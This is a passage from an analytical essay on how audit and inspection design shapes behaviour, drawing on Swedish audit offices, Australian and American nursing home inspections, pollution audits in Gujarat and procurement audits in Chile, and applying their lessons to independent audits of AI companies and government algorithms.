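*Performance or Compliance?* (1999), by Christopher Pollitt and colleagues, examined performance audit in five European countries, including Sweden before the merger. According to Ahlbäck Öberg and Bringselius, it found that Swedish auditors emphasised scientific method and put much less weight on compliance. Svärdsten Nymans reports that it also found more audits of management systems than of the three Es in the countries studied. The Auditors General were therefore largely responsible for the emphasis on rules, but probably not for the attention to administration. The Swedish figures for 2009 and 2010 fit this explanation, because intensive rule-checking declined while audits of administration became more common.

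In a later review of research on audit offices, *Is auditing the new evaluation?*, Pierre, Peters and de Fine Licht (2018) similarly concluded that as auditors took over work from professional evaluators, the emphasis moved towards how policies were administered. Even an auditor with no particular interest in rules may say less than an evaluator would about whether a policy works.

Britain's National Audit Office may also have paid less attention to results over time. In *Performance Auditing Trends at a Supreme Audit Institution*, Michael, Ferry and colleagues (2025) counted words they associated with finance, performance, risk and compliance in 7,504 of its performance audit reports and related documents from 1999 to 2021. They conclude that after 2010 financial words made up a larger share of the text and performance words a smaller one, while compliance words stayed roughly level. A change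 of governing party made no significant difference.

This is weak evidence about what the auditors did, because "process", "control" and "act" all count as compliance words regardless of context. The timing is also uncertain. The researchers describe charts in which performance words decline from about 2014, but financial words rise clearly only from about 2019. They also cite a separate history of the British audit office, based partly on interviews. It found that the office shifted its interest from outcomes towards management after a new head took over in 2009 and budgets came under pressure. If that history is right, a change of leader influenced the work in Britain as well, though the office did not turn towards rules.

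### What changed after parliament intervened

In 2007 the Swedish parliament ordered an inquiry into the office. The inquiry reported in 2009 that nothing in the preparations for the merger suggested that parliament had wanted a new approach to performance audit. Drawing partly on the early classification, it called for more audits of the three Es. Since January 2011 the law has made these the main aim of performance audits. Parliament also abolished the board. Reports now go to the parliamentary committee responsible for the subject, and the government has four months to say what it has done or plans to do in response.

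Thomas Carrington, an accounting researcher at Stockholm University, surveyed 116 civil servants with experience of the office's performance audits (*Consulting or Holding to Account?*, 2017). Of the 86 who answered the question on change, about a third said an audit had led to large or very large changes. Almost half had said so in a similar survey in Norway, and about a fifth in Estonia.

Civil servants who saw the auditors as something like consultants reported more change, while media pressure had no clear effect. Those who said the audit had brought extra controls, work or costs, or had applied regulations in too much detail, also reported more change. Few reported heavy burdens of this kind, which Carrington takes as a sign that the office had moved away from compliance audit, though he had no survey from before 2011 for comparison.

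Both links with change are partly circular. Carrington's measure of a consulting relationship included whether employees wanted to make changes after reading the report, and an organisation that makes many changes is likely to have more work as a result. A change also does not show that a service improved. Still, the survey suggests that demanding audits and helpful ones can both lead to action.

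The office still faces the problem of choosing criteria. Its publication *What is performance auditing?* explains that parliament's goals are often broad, so auditors have to interpret them before they can measure outcomes. They often do this in dialogue with the agencies they audit, which may produce more realistic criteria but also gives those agencies some influence over them.

In February 2026 the Swedish National Audit Office reported that two agencies were not dealing effectively with changes in the circumstances of people who received social insurance. Some recipients risked getting the wrong payments and later having to repay large sums. An audit like this examines how an agency handles its cases, but it also concerns the effects on the people who depend on the agency.

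### The case for checking rules

Öhman and colleagues conclude that the office was trying to serve democratic values as well as economic ones, so they don't treat its rule-checking as simply a failure. They cite the argument that breaking rules can damage and demoralise an organisation, and that following them can make the public sector more lawful, democratic and effective.

This argument is especially strong in Sweden, where ministers may not intervene in an agency's individual decisions or in how it applies the law. Parliament therefore can't rely on a minister to correct an agency that treats people unlawfully, and has good reason to want an auditor to check whether agencies follow the law.

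Legality and equal treatment are also results that citizens are owed, whether or not they save money. A tax office might collect more revenue at lower cost by ignoring people's appeals, and auditors who considered only revenue and cost could praise it. Even Bringselius, who documented the auditors' objections to the new approach, later argued in *Efficiency, economy and effectiveness—but what about ethics?* (2018) that the three Es were too narrow and that audit offices should add ethics.

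Some scholars reply that compliance and performance are separate questions and that compliance doesn't belong in a performance audit. A member of parliament who receives a "performance audit" may assume that somebody has checked whether the programme works. This is a reason to label audits accurately and to do both kinds, not to stop checking legality.

Auditors can also test legality and equal treatment directly. A 2010 audit, one of the 28 on the three Es, examined a merger of government agencies that parliament had hoped would lead to more equal treatment. Neither parliament nor the government had defined equal treatment, so the auditors set their own criteria. They expected the differences between local offices to have shrunk significantly between 2004 and 2009, and response times to be similar across offices. The grades for rule-checking don't distinguish audits that tested agencies'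 decisions in this way from audits that only looked for the right documents, so the 139 audits with some rule-checking may include both.

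## Nursing home inspection in Australia and the United States

Another argument for checking rules is that it makes inspectors consistent. Two inspectors who measure the same bedroom should get the same figure, but they may disagree about whether the nursing home is pleasant to live in. Consistency matters to a home that could lose money over a bad report, and to a family choosing between homes. In the late 1980s, Australia and the United States inspected nursing homes so differently that researchers could compare how often inspectors in each country agreed.

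John and Valerie Braithwaite, social scientists at the Australian National University, expected the precise American rules to produce more agreement than Australia's vague ones. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), they explain why they changed their minds. They distinguish reliability, which means repeated measurements agree, from validity, which means the measurements are right. A 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long is reliable but not valid, because everyone who uses it gets the same wrong answer.

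They also distinguish rules, which specify what to do in a particular circumstance, from standards, which set a goal and let people choose how to meet it. One American rule barred a man and a woman in adjoining rooms from sharing a toilet. An inspector in Chicago chose to overlook it for two residents who were too ill to use a toilet. One Australian standard required staff to respect residents' dignity.

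### Australia's 31 standards

The Australian government introduced 31 standards in 1987, after a series of scandals and two parliamentary inquiries. It had negotiated them with the industry, professional bodies, unions and consumer groups, and they all accepted wording so broad that critics dismissed it as "motherhood statements". Teams of two or three government inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. They talked to whichever residents they thought could tell them most, and rated the home on each standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". A home that fell short had to agree on a plan of action, but the government seldom imposed penalties.

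To test whether such ratings were reliable, the researchers sent an experienced nurse into 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria at the same time as the official team. The nurse and the team did not discuss the standards during the visit, and each rated the home without knowing the other's ratings. They then met, argued over their differences and could change their minds.

The total score across all 31 standards had a reliability coefficient of 0.93 for the blind ratings and 0.96 after the two sides conferred, where 1 means perfect consistency. On the standard requiring a "homelike environment", the two sides' blind ratings matched in 88 percent of homes, rising to 94 percent after discussion, although nobody the researchers knew had expected that standard to be reliable.

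Inspectors can agree often by chance if nearly every home passes. Two inspectors who each gave "met" at random nine times out of ten would both give it 81 percent of the time. Braithwaite and Braithwaite checked for this and found that on 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the homes had passed. The nurses and the teams also agreed about failures as often as about passes, so chance is not a good explanation for their agreement.

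The inspectors could agree about whether a home was homelike because they relied on residents' answers rather than their own taste. They asked residents whether they could put up mementos and whether there were inviting places to sit with friends. They also relied on residents' opinions of the food. Managers of nursing home chains complained that two of their homes had served identical food and received different ratings, but the researchers saw no inconsistency if residents liked the food in one home and not in the other.

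### The American results

By 1986 there were more than 500 federal rules for American nursing homes. Most states added their own, so most inspectors were supposed to check over a thousand. Braithwaite and Braithwaite collected three American studies in which two teams had inspected the same homes.

| Place | Homes | Time between inspections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
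| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the rules that the first had cited |

In Tennessee the second team found twice as many deficiencies as the first, and in Wisconsin the number also rose sharply. Any problems that homes fixed before the second team arrived would have reduced the number, so they can't explain the increase.

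These percentages are not directly comparable with the Australian ones because they leave out the rules that both teams thought a home had met. A long list also gives two inspectors more ways to record the same problem under different rules. The researchers accept this second point but don't think it excuses the system, because knowing the statistical reason for inconsistent citations doesn't help the home that receives them.

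Other research in Wisconsin avoids some of the difficulty of comparing two countries. Five pairs of nursing home professionals visited nine homes and rated the quality of care on 11 criteria, with an average reliability of 0.78. So Americans could agree about the quality of care when they had a short list, although these raters were doing research and did not have to defend their findings against a home's lawyers. In a later sample of 65 homes, ratings of this kind were almost unrelated to the number of citations government inspectors had issued.

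More recent evidence complicates the argument. In *Reliability of the Nursing Home Survey Process*, Lee, Gajewski and Thompson (2006) had two teams inspect homes in Kansas together. The teams largely agreed on how many deficiencies a home had, with a coefficient of 0.87 for all deficiencies and 0.76 for serious ones. But they often disagreed about which rule the home had broken, how serious the problem was and how widespread it was.

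Braithwaite and Braithwaite had proposed a "reliability paradox", in which making each part of a body of rules more precise makes the whole less reliable. In Kansas, the whole was more reliable than the parts. The Kansas teams had an easier task than the Australian raters because they saw the same things at the same time, whereas about half the disagreements in Australia arose because the two sides had collected different information. Even so, the Kansas result suggests that a long list most reduces the reliability of individual findings, which managers need to know what to fix.

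### Why precise rules produced inconsistent inspections

The American list of standards grew because almost everyone involved wanted more precision. A home that failed a broad standard would complain that a similar home had passed, and its industry association would ask for tighter wording. Consumer groups agreed because they thought vague standards were hard to enforce. Legislators wanted to limit inspectors' discretion, and scientific advisers wanted every inspector to measure the same thing in the same way. Over the years, lawmakers split one standard into two, then split each of those again.

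No team could check a thousand rules in one visit. Inspectors forgot some and kept returning to others. One inspector in the Midwest estimated that her colleagues used a tenth of their state's rules repeatedly and never used most of the rest. Inspectors also tended to find problems in their own field, such as pharmacy or nursing. One team marked every dietary rule as met because the food problems looked too serious to examine in the time available. A dietician who arrived two weeks later found that the home had broken many of those rules.

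American inspectors coped by noticing a problem first and then looking for a rule to record it under. They might find one rule or three, depending on how hard they searched. The team leader then ticked "met" for all the remaining rules without reading them, so most of the ratings had no evidence behind them. Australian teams could discuss their standards one by one, listing the good and bad points under each. They also had to explain every rating to the home's managers, so they noticed when they had not collected enough evidence.

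Detailed instructions on how to check each rule made things worse, because managers learned what inspectors would look for and prepared the documents. "You can fool most inspectors on most standards with paper compliance," one administrator told the researchers. An inspector who looked beyond the documents disagreed with colleagues who had not, and so seemed unreliable. In a New York evaluation, inspectors had to judge from a patient's chart whether a pressure sore was healing. One inspector watched staff treat the sore and found it was getting worse, and the evaluators recorded this as a departure from the instructions.

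Until 1990, American inspectors also had to choose a random sample of residents. The researchers watched four nurses spend 37 minutes debating whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for sampling purposes. Other inspectors secretly added residents who seemed neglected. Braithwaite and Braithwaite conclude that inspectors should follow leads, as detectives do. This is a good way to find neglect, but inspectors who seek out the worst cases cannot use them to estimate how common neglect is.

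### Ritualism in the homes

American nursing homes provide some of the clearest examples of ritualism, in which people keep following a procedure after losing sight of its purpose. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes several forms, based on fieldwork from the 1980s to the 2000s. In documentation ritualism, staff keep accurate records but provide poor care. In rule ritualism, officials write a new rule instead of solving the problem.

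Some records were false. Residents who cannot move themselves need staff to turn them regularly, or they develop pressure sores. In a study by Bates-Jensen and colleagues that the book cites, records showed two-hourly turning for 95 percent of the residents at risk, but 78 percent were not moving even once every three hours. Some inspectors tested the records by marking the knots of residents' restraints with a felt pen and coming back later. They usually found that nobody had untied the knots, although the records showed that staff had released the residents.

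Even records with no fraudulent entries could be useless. In one Chicago home, the care staff could not see the residents' care plans. When an inspector asked what the plans were for, a nurse answered, "To show the state surveyors, that's what." Another home had to add goals to its care plans and chose easy ones, such as a resident keeping food out of her purse on three days out of seven.

Homes often responded to bad findings in the same way. They rarely disputed a citation that carried no penalty. They promised to write a new policy, hold a training session or dismiss someone they had already planned to dismiss, but the problem had often returned by a later inspection.

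Australian homes had rituals too. Inspectors encouraged homes to set up residents' committees, and the estimated share of Queensland homes with one rose from 3 percent in 1986 to 90 percent in 1991. Valerie Braithwaite attended a meeting in a country town, and no resident raised anything. The resident chairing it told her that "someone from the government" required the meetings, and asked Braithwaite whether she was doing it right.

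### What the Australian inspectors missed

The Australian study has several weaknesses. It checked agreement using one nurse rather than a second team, although the researchers argue that this should have reduced agreement, since a nurse working alone was more likely to miss something. The study measured agreement only within each state, and the researchers thought there were serious inconsistencies between states. Australian homes were also much smaller than American ones, with a median of 38 beds. Agreement was about the same in large and small Australian homes, so size probably isn't the main explanation, but the two countries differed in many other ways. Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that their conclusion about the two systems "may simply not be true".

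Reliable ratings could also be wrong. Inspectors checked that residents controlled their own money by asking staff to explain the system, looking at documents and asking residents about problems. Two inspectors who did this would usually agree, but both could miss a theft that a full audit of the accounts would have found. American inspectors systematically watched staff give out medicines and often found errors in 10 percent or more of cases. Australian inspections consistently missed such errors. Australian inspectors also rated 94 percent of homes as meeting the standard on pain, while the researchers believed they were seeing residents in needless pain.

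The study therefore undermines the claim that consistency requires precise rules, but it does not establish that Australian residents received better care. Some evidence suggests that care improved. In a survey of 405 directors of nursing, who ran the homes, 70 percent said their first inspection had made them more motivated to improve their homes. But the survey recorded managers' opinions and did not measure residents' health.

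### From inspection to accreditation

The Australian system had weakened well before the government replaced it. Officials had intended to inspect every home once a year but struggled to do so even every two years. They had also planned to interpret the standards more strictly as homes improved, but by 1994, according to Braithwaite and colleagues, they were treating the standards as minimums and taking pride in the rising number of homes that complied. Advocacy groups had turned to other issues, while two industry associations competed to resist the inspectors, and one kept files on individual inspectors.

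A new government came to power in 1996 and replaced the inspections with accreditation under a 1997 law. The accreditation agency belonged to the government, but homes paid much of its cost through fees of about US$7,000 for a home with 60 beds. A home could nominate one member of the team that assessed it, though by 2005 only a fifth did so. The criteria, now 44 expected outcomes, still concerned results, but assessors spent more of their time on documents and management systems and less on interviewing residents and watching staff care for them.

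The agency reported in 2005 that 98.7 percent of homes complied with every expected outcome. It counted homes as compliant if they had failed but later corrected the problem. At one inspection the researchers attended, all three assessors privately agreed that the care was poor but then told the managers only about the home's strengths.

Accreditation had some benefits. It pushed homes to show that they were improving, and some brought in consultants who could measure residents' pain on a tested scale. Braithwaite and colleagues thought homes were dealing with pain more effectively than in the 1990s, even though assessors found fewer failures. Auditors who examine a home's systems can help residents if those systems measure what happens to them.

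New scandals at the end of the 1990s forced the government to spend more on inspection and make more unannounced visits, but serious failures continued. The Australian Department of Health's *Review of National Aged Care Quality Regulatory Processes* (2017) examined why regulators had failed to detect years of poor care at Oakden, a home in South Australia. *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* (Sheehy, 2019) reported that inspectors had found failures at 45 of the 72 Australian homes run by the health company Bupa, and serious risks to residents at 22 of them. Repeated warnings had not made the company fix these problems.

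Sheehy blames "responsive regulation", an approach John Braithwaite helped develop, in which regulators start with persuasion and use penalties only if it fails. Braithwaite and colleagues had criticised Australia in 2007 for using penalties too little. Both criticisms are about what happens after a bad finding, and better criteria cannot fix that.

A national inquiry, the Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, then examined the whole system. Its *Final Report* (2021) made 148 recommendations. COTA, which represents older Australians, quotes the commissioners in its briefing *Final Report of Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety*. They concluded that substandard care reflected both poorly performing providers and "fundamental systemic flaws" in how the country designed and governed aged care.

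Australia's 1987-style inspections lasted about ten years and had weakened by the seventh, though the language of outcomes survived much longer. The government abandoned them because they lost funding and political support while the industry gained influence, not because inspectors disagreed with one another. One country's experience cannot establish how long such inspections usually last, but it suggests that somebody outside the industry has to keep demanding them, because talking to residents takes time and produces findings that owners resent. Congress did this for GAO, while in Australia the advocacy groups stopped pressing and returned only after the scandals.

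Since November 2025, Australian homes have had to meet seven new standards, which the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Strengthened Aged Care Quality Standards* describes as "more detailed and measurable" than the previous ones. The commission inspects homes against outcomes and lists actions that could help a home achieve each one. The first assessments will take three years, according to My Aged Care's *Aged Care Quality Standards*, a government guide for the public. The added detail may help inspectors recognise poor clinical care, which the 1987 inspections often missed. But if inspectors begin to treat the suggested actions as requirements, homes will have a new list of documents to prepare.

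## Pollution audits in India and procurement audits in Chile

Studies in India and Chile came closer than the nursing home research to isolating the effect of audit design. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed who chose, paid and checked the pollution auditors of some industrial plants and left other plants under the old system. In Chile, economists compared public agencies just above and just below a secret threshold at which audits became more likely.

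Pollution audits in Gujarat were based on measured results, but many auditors reported false ones. Chile's procurement auditors were independent of the agencies they examined, but their checklist led officials to avoid the government's preferred purchasing method.

### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. The firm sent its report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that submitted no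 report could lose its water and electricity.

The plants could not narrow the audit's scope or soften its criterion, because the rules fixed the report's format and the law set the pollution limits. As further safeguards, auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

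The low prices of audits suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. Taking and analysing all the required samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably writing down readings they had never taken. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator ignored them, but lost.

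### The experiment

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a reformed audit system for 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
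| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-measurement | None that the auditors knew about | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods. Near the end of the second year, they also took readings at some plants audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings in both groups.

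Under the usual system, auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings were within the legal limit. The colleges put the figure at 56 percent. The gap was wider for particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets that come out of a boiler's chimney. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent. The researchers chose these plants partly to cover audit firms that also worked in the reformed system, so the figures may not describe every auditor in the state.

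### Why readings clustered just below the limit

The legal limit for particulate matter was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the usual system placed 73 percent of plants in the narrow band between 75 and 100 percent of that limit (about 113 to 150 milligrams).

Such a cluster could arise without cheating. Cleaning chimney gases costs money, so plants might do just enough to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. In either case, the colleges would have found the same cluster when they repeated the measurements. Instead, they found only 19 percent of plants in the band, with the rest spread widely on both sides.

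An auditor who invents a reading has reason to choose a number slightly below the limit. A reading over the limit could lose him his client, and Duflo and colleagues presume that a very low one would be more likely to attract the regulator's attention. The auditors' reports therefore hid good performance as well as bad. The colleges found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because writing down a reading just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one.

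An audit designed to test results can still become a paperwork check. Auditors in Gujarat were supposed to measure pollution against a numerical limit, and they had access to the chimneys. But they reduced the audits to paperwork because accurate measurement cost more and could lose them clients.

### What the reform changed

In the reformed group, the gap between the auditors' and the colleges' compliance figures shrank from 29 percentage points to about five. Some false reporting continued. Auditors placed 39 percent of plants in the narrow band for particulate matter, while the colleges found 14 percent there.

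Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed one. The improvement therefore isn't explained by better auditors being keener to join the new system. These firms evidently knew how to report high readings when they had reason to.

Plants in the reformed group also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution in both groups, including at plants that had never submitted a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28 percent.

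Most of that reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had evidence that the readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained over the limit. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where its own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad finding was likely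 to bring a severe penalty.

### A package of four measures

The researchers introduced random assignment, fixed pay from a central pool and re-measurement together, and then added the bonus. They had too few plants to test each measure separately, so the experiment doesn't show which ones had the most effect. The Gujarat results also don't prove that companies shouldn't pay their auditors, because the researchers never changed the source of the money on its own.

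They also doubted that some of the measures would work alone. An auditor could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked the readings. Checks would achieve less if plants could choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment would help little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling through the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, when the bonus for accuracy began. The comparison group had no similar jump. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus, and something else could have changed for the reformed group at the same time.

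The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that over a longer period the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors they were checking. Those who check auditors therefore also need an incentive to report honestly.

### What India adopted

Gujarat made much of the reform permanent. According to 3ie (2019), which funds policy evaluations and had supported the experiment, the regulator introduced random allocation, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors in January 2015. 3ie does not list the bonus among these changes. J-PAL says that software now assigns the auditors, so that officials cannot influence the choice either, and that plants pay a fixed cost for their audits.

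In the permanent scheme the polluter still pays, but it can no longer choose its auditor or bargain over the fee. That may be enough, since a plant in that position has little to offer an auditor except a bribe. But the plants in the experiment paid nothing, so the results don't settle the question.

India's national rules are less clear. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued Environment Audit Rules that require random assignment of auditors but also list audits that auditors carry out "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company responsible for the project. The rules leave the size and payment of fees to later guidelines. They authorize auditors to enter premises and take samples for audits that government bodies assign, but that provision does not mention audits that companies assign.

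In *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), Mongabay India interprets the rules as allowing companies to hire their own auditors, and notes that the rules don't address conflicts of interest arising from payment. The rules do bar auditors from other financial ties to the company. Enforcement may be a bigger obstacle, because almost half the posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025.

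### Chile's audit threshold

Chile's national audit office, the Contraloría, already had much of what the experimenters in Gujarat had to create. Agencies cannot choose it as their auditor, and it is well funded by international standards. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) examined how its audits affected public agencies' purchasing.

Chilean agencies mostly buy in one of two ways. In an auction, officials publish their selection criteria and any qualified supplier can bid. Losing bidders can complain if they suspect irregularities. In a direct contract, officials choose the supplier themselves, usually after getting a single quote. They must justify doing so with one of 21 permitted reasons, such as an emergency or the lack of any other supplier. The government had been encouraging auctions and discouraging overuse of direct contracts.

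The Contraloría tends to audit larger or riskier agencies, so simply comparing audited and unaudited agencies would be misleading. In 2011 and 2012, it scored each agency's importance using measures such as budget and staff numbers, then divided the agencies it considered medium-risk into low, medium and high importance. The researchers compared agencies just above and just below the dividing lines. These agencies were much alike, but those just above a line were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. The agencies didn't know that the score existed, so they could not try to stay below a line.

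Agencies just above the line then spent 7 to 9 percentage points less of their purchasing budget through auctions and 6 to 8 points more through direct contracts. Auditors examined contracts from earlier years, so these were new purchases by officials who were learning what an audit involved. Officials justified more than half of the increase in direct contracts as emergencies, a claim that is hard to disprove afterwards.

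The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Most agencies just above the line would have had the same audit status just below it, so the extra audits must have had a very large effect to move the average this much. Taken literally, the figures imply that an audit moved 38 to 49 percent of an agency's spending away from auctions. Gerardino and colleagues consider that quite large and warn against relying on it, because the difference in audit rates was too small for a precise estimate.

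### Why auctions produced more findings

Suppose an auction has 40 steps an auditor can check and a direct contract has 10. An official makes a mistake in 5 percent of steps, whichever method she uses, and the auditor catches every mistake. On average, the auction produces two findings (40 × 0.05) and the direct contract half a finding (10 × 0.05). If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one finding is 87 percent for the auction and 40 percent for the direct contract.

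The official is equally careful in both cases, but she looks four times worse when she uses an auction, the more open method. She would have to cut her error rate to 1.25 percent to average half a finding per auction, and switching to direct contracts is easier.

The real checklist also had many more checks specific to auctions (53 possible checks) than to direct contracts (between four and seven), plus others that applied to both. Some auction checks were about fairness, such as whether the documents favoured a particular supplier, while others were about form, such as whether the call for bids gave the responsible officer's name and email address.

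Ordinary audit reports listed only the problems found, not the checks made, so the Contraloría agreed to carry out extra audits in 2015 and record everything. These covered 105 contracts at 18 agencies. On average, auditors made about 19 checks on a direct contract and found 1.8 infractions, while they made about 51 checks on an auction and found 3.9. That is about 9 infractions per hundred checks for direct contracts and 8 for auctions. Auditors found more infractions in auctions because they had more to check, not because agencies were more careless with them.

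Most of the extra checks concerned how officials awarded the contract, where the two methods differ most. Auctions still had more checks after the researchers adjusted for contract size and product type, so it is unlikely that auditors checked them more simply because they were bigger or more complicated purchases.

Officials had reasons to care about the findings, though few expected to be dismissed. In a survey of 213 procurement officers, two-thirds said a reprimand from a supervisor was very likely after a finding of this kind, and 45 percent said the same about damage to their careers. Almost three-quarters thought the consequences would be at least as bad as losing 5 percent of their salary. Only 27 percent of the officers contacted replied, about a decade after the audits in the main study.

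The survey also helps to rule out other explanations. The median officer spent only five hours on the audit, so it is unlikely to have left officials too busy to organise auctions. Only about 4 percent expected to escape scrutiny the following year, so that belief is unlikely to explain their behaviour either.

### The cost of the switch

Direct contracts are sometimes a better choice than auctions, for instance when a hospital urgently needs a part that only one company makes. Other researchers have found that giving officials more discretion can improve price and quality, particularly in well-run governments.

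The changes in Chile look harmful, though. Agencies moved from auctions with more than three bidders to direct contracts with a single quote. They became less likely to buy from large suppliers, suppliers in other regions and suppliers they had not used before. Prices rose by 10 to 15 percent among the products the researchers could compare, but these were a small and unusual group. Goods with clear units, such as litres or kilograms, made up only about 2 percent of spending, and the researchers looked only at those whose purchasing methods had shifted most.

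In the second year, the effect was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. By then, many agencies below the line had also been audited, and officials often exchanged information about audits with colleagues elsewhere. The difference between the groups may therefore have shrunk because both had learned the same lesson.

Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies. Auditors could check only a sample of the steps in each auction, so that auctions and direct contracts face the same number of checks, although they might miss some infractions. They could examine more closely whether an official had a good reason to avoid an auction. Or they could audit direct contracts more often, which the Contraloría began to do in response to the study. All of these keep the compliance audit but direct more of it at the most important decision, whether to hold an auction.

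### Re-measuring an AI system

Neither study involved AI, and the Gujarat result depends on conditions that AI audits often lack. The law already specified which pollutants to measure and the limit for each, and both auditors used the same standard method. A second auditor of the medical chatbot would have to decide which questions to ask and which answers count as dangerous. If she found twice as many dangerous answers as the first auditor reported, he might have lied, or she might have asked harder questions.

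Chance is a smaller problem. If the chatbot's true rate of dangerous answers is one in 25, as the first auditor found, a second auditor who asks 500 similar questions should find about 20 dangerous answers, but the count will usually fall anywhere between 11 and 29. More questions would narrow that range relative to the number asked. Pollution readings also vary from day to day, so the researchers in Gujarat averaged many of them. A lenient auditor's results will keep coming out too low, instead of erring in both directions as an honest auditor's would.

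The second auditor could instead repeat the original questions on a saved copy of the chatbot and have other doctors grade the answers by the same written rules. This would reveal dishonest reporting by the first auditor, which was the main problem in Gujarat. But it would not test whether the questions resembled those patients ask, so the two auditors could agree and both be wrong, as Australian nursing home inspectors sometimes were.

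Surprise inspections are also harder with AI. The engineering colleges could inspect a factory without warning. An AI auditor who needs the company to set up special access cannot surprise it in the same way, though she could ask some of her questions through an ordinary customer account.

### Choosing and paying AI auditors

The conflict of interest carries over to AI audits more easily than the method of measurement does. An AI company that hires its own auditor, as EU law lets large online platforms do, can look for a lenient one just as a textile plant can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced AI developers, recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the audited company, and waiting periods before staff move between the auditor and the company. It also says lead auditors should hold no direct equity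 in the company. It suggests that publishing the terms of the audit may improve quality where clients pay auditors directly.

These measures would leave a company free to choose and pay its auditor. Gujarat's old system also had safeguards for client-paid audits, and those safeguards failed. The comparison is loose, though, because Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports that the regulator hardly read. A well-known AI auditor whose reports attract attention might have more to lose from a false one. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in markets with a few large audit firms, but add that recent American history gives little reason to rely on it without regulation.

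Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms doing much the same work, so almost any firm could audit any plant. An auditor of an advanced AI developer may need months to learn how the company's systems work, and few firms may be able to do it. The researchers suggest that where auditors need a long time to learn about a client, a regulator could assign them for several years at a time.

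### Checklists for AI companies

The Chilean result requires only that auditees can choose between a procedure with many checkable steps and one with few, and that audit findings have consequences for the people who choose. It doesn't require an agreed quantity to measure.

The chatbot company might have a full safety review with 40 documented steps for major updates and a short review with 10 for minor ones. If its auditor counts missing signatures and late forms, the full review will usually produce more findings. Managers may then start to describe more updates as minor, much as Chilean officials declared more emergencies. A company that logs every dangerous answer could also fare worse in an audit than one that keeps no log, because its auditor would have more failures to report.

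A company may have less incentive to change how it works to satisfy an audit when it pays the auditor, since it can ask for a gentler report instead. The incentive would be stronger if an independent auditor's findings could stop a release. Removing the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits could therefore make a badly designed checklist more harmful.

An AI auditor could apply the Chilean remedy by first examining why the company judged a short review to be enough, then checking whether staff completed it. She could also check whether the company called a larger share of its updates minor after its first audit than before. A sharp rise would be a reason to look at those updates more closely.

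## Public audit offices that examined government algorithms

Dutch public auditors have examined government algorithms since 2021. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the country's supreme audit institution, chooses its own subjects, has special legal powers to audit and publishes its reports. It has the kind of independence that researchers in Gujarat had to arrange for pollution auditors. In 2022 the court audited nine algorithms and found that six fell short. Its auditors read documents, interviewed staff and looked at the models, but they did not measure how often any of the algorithms was wrong.

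### The Dutch framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit first had to write its own criteria because the government had no basic requirements for algorithms. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced the court's framework, which is based on existing laws, guidelines and technical standards. It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management (ordinary controls on passwords, software changes and backups). Ethics, the fifth theme, runs through the other four.

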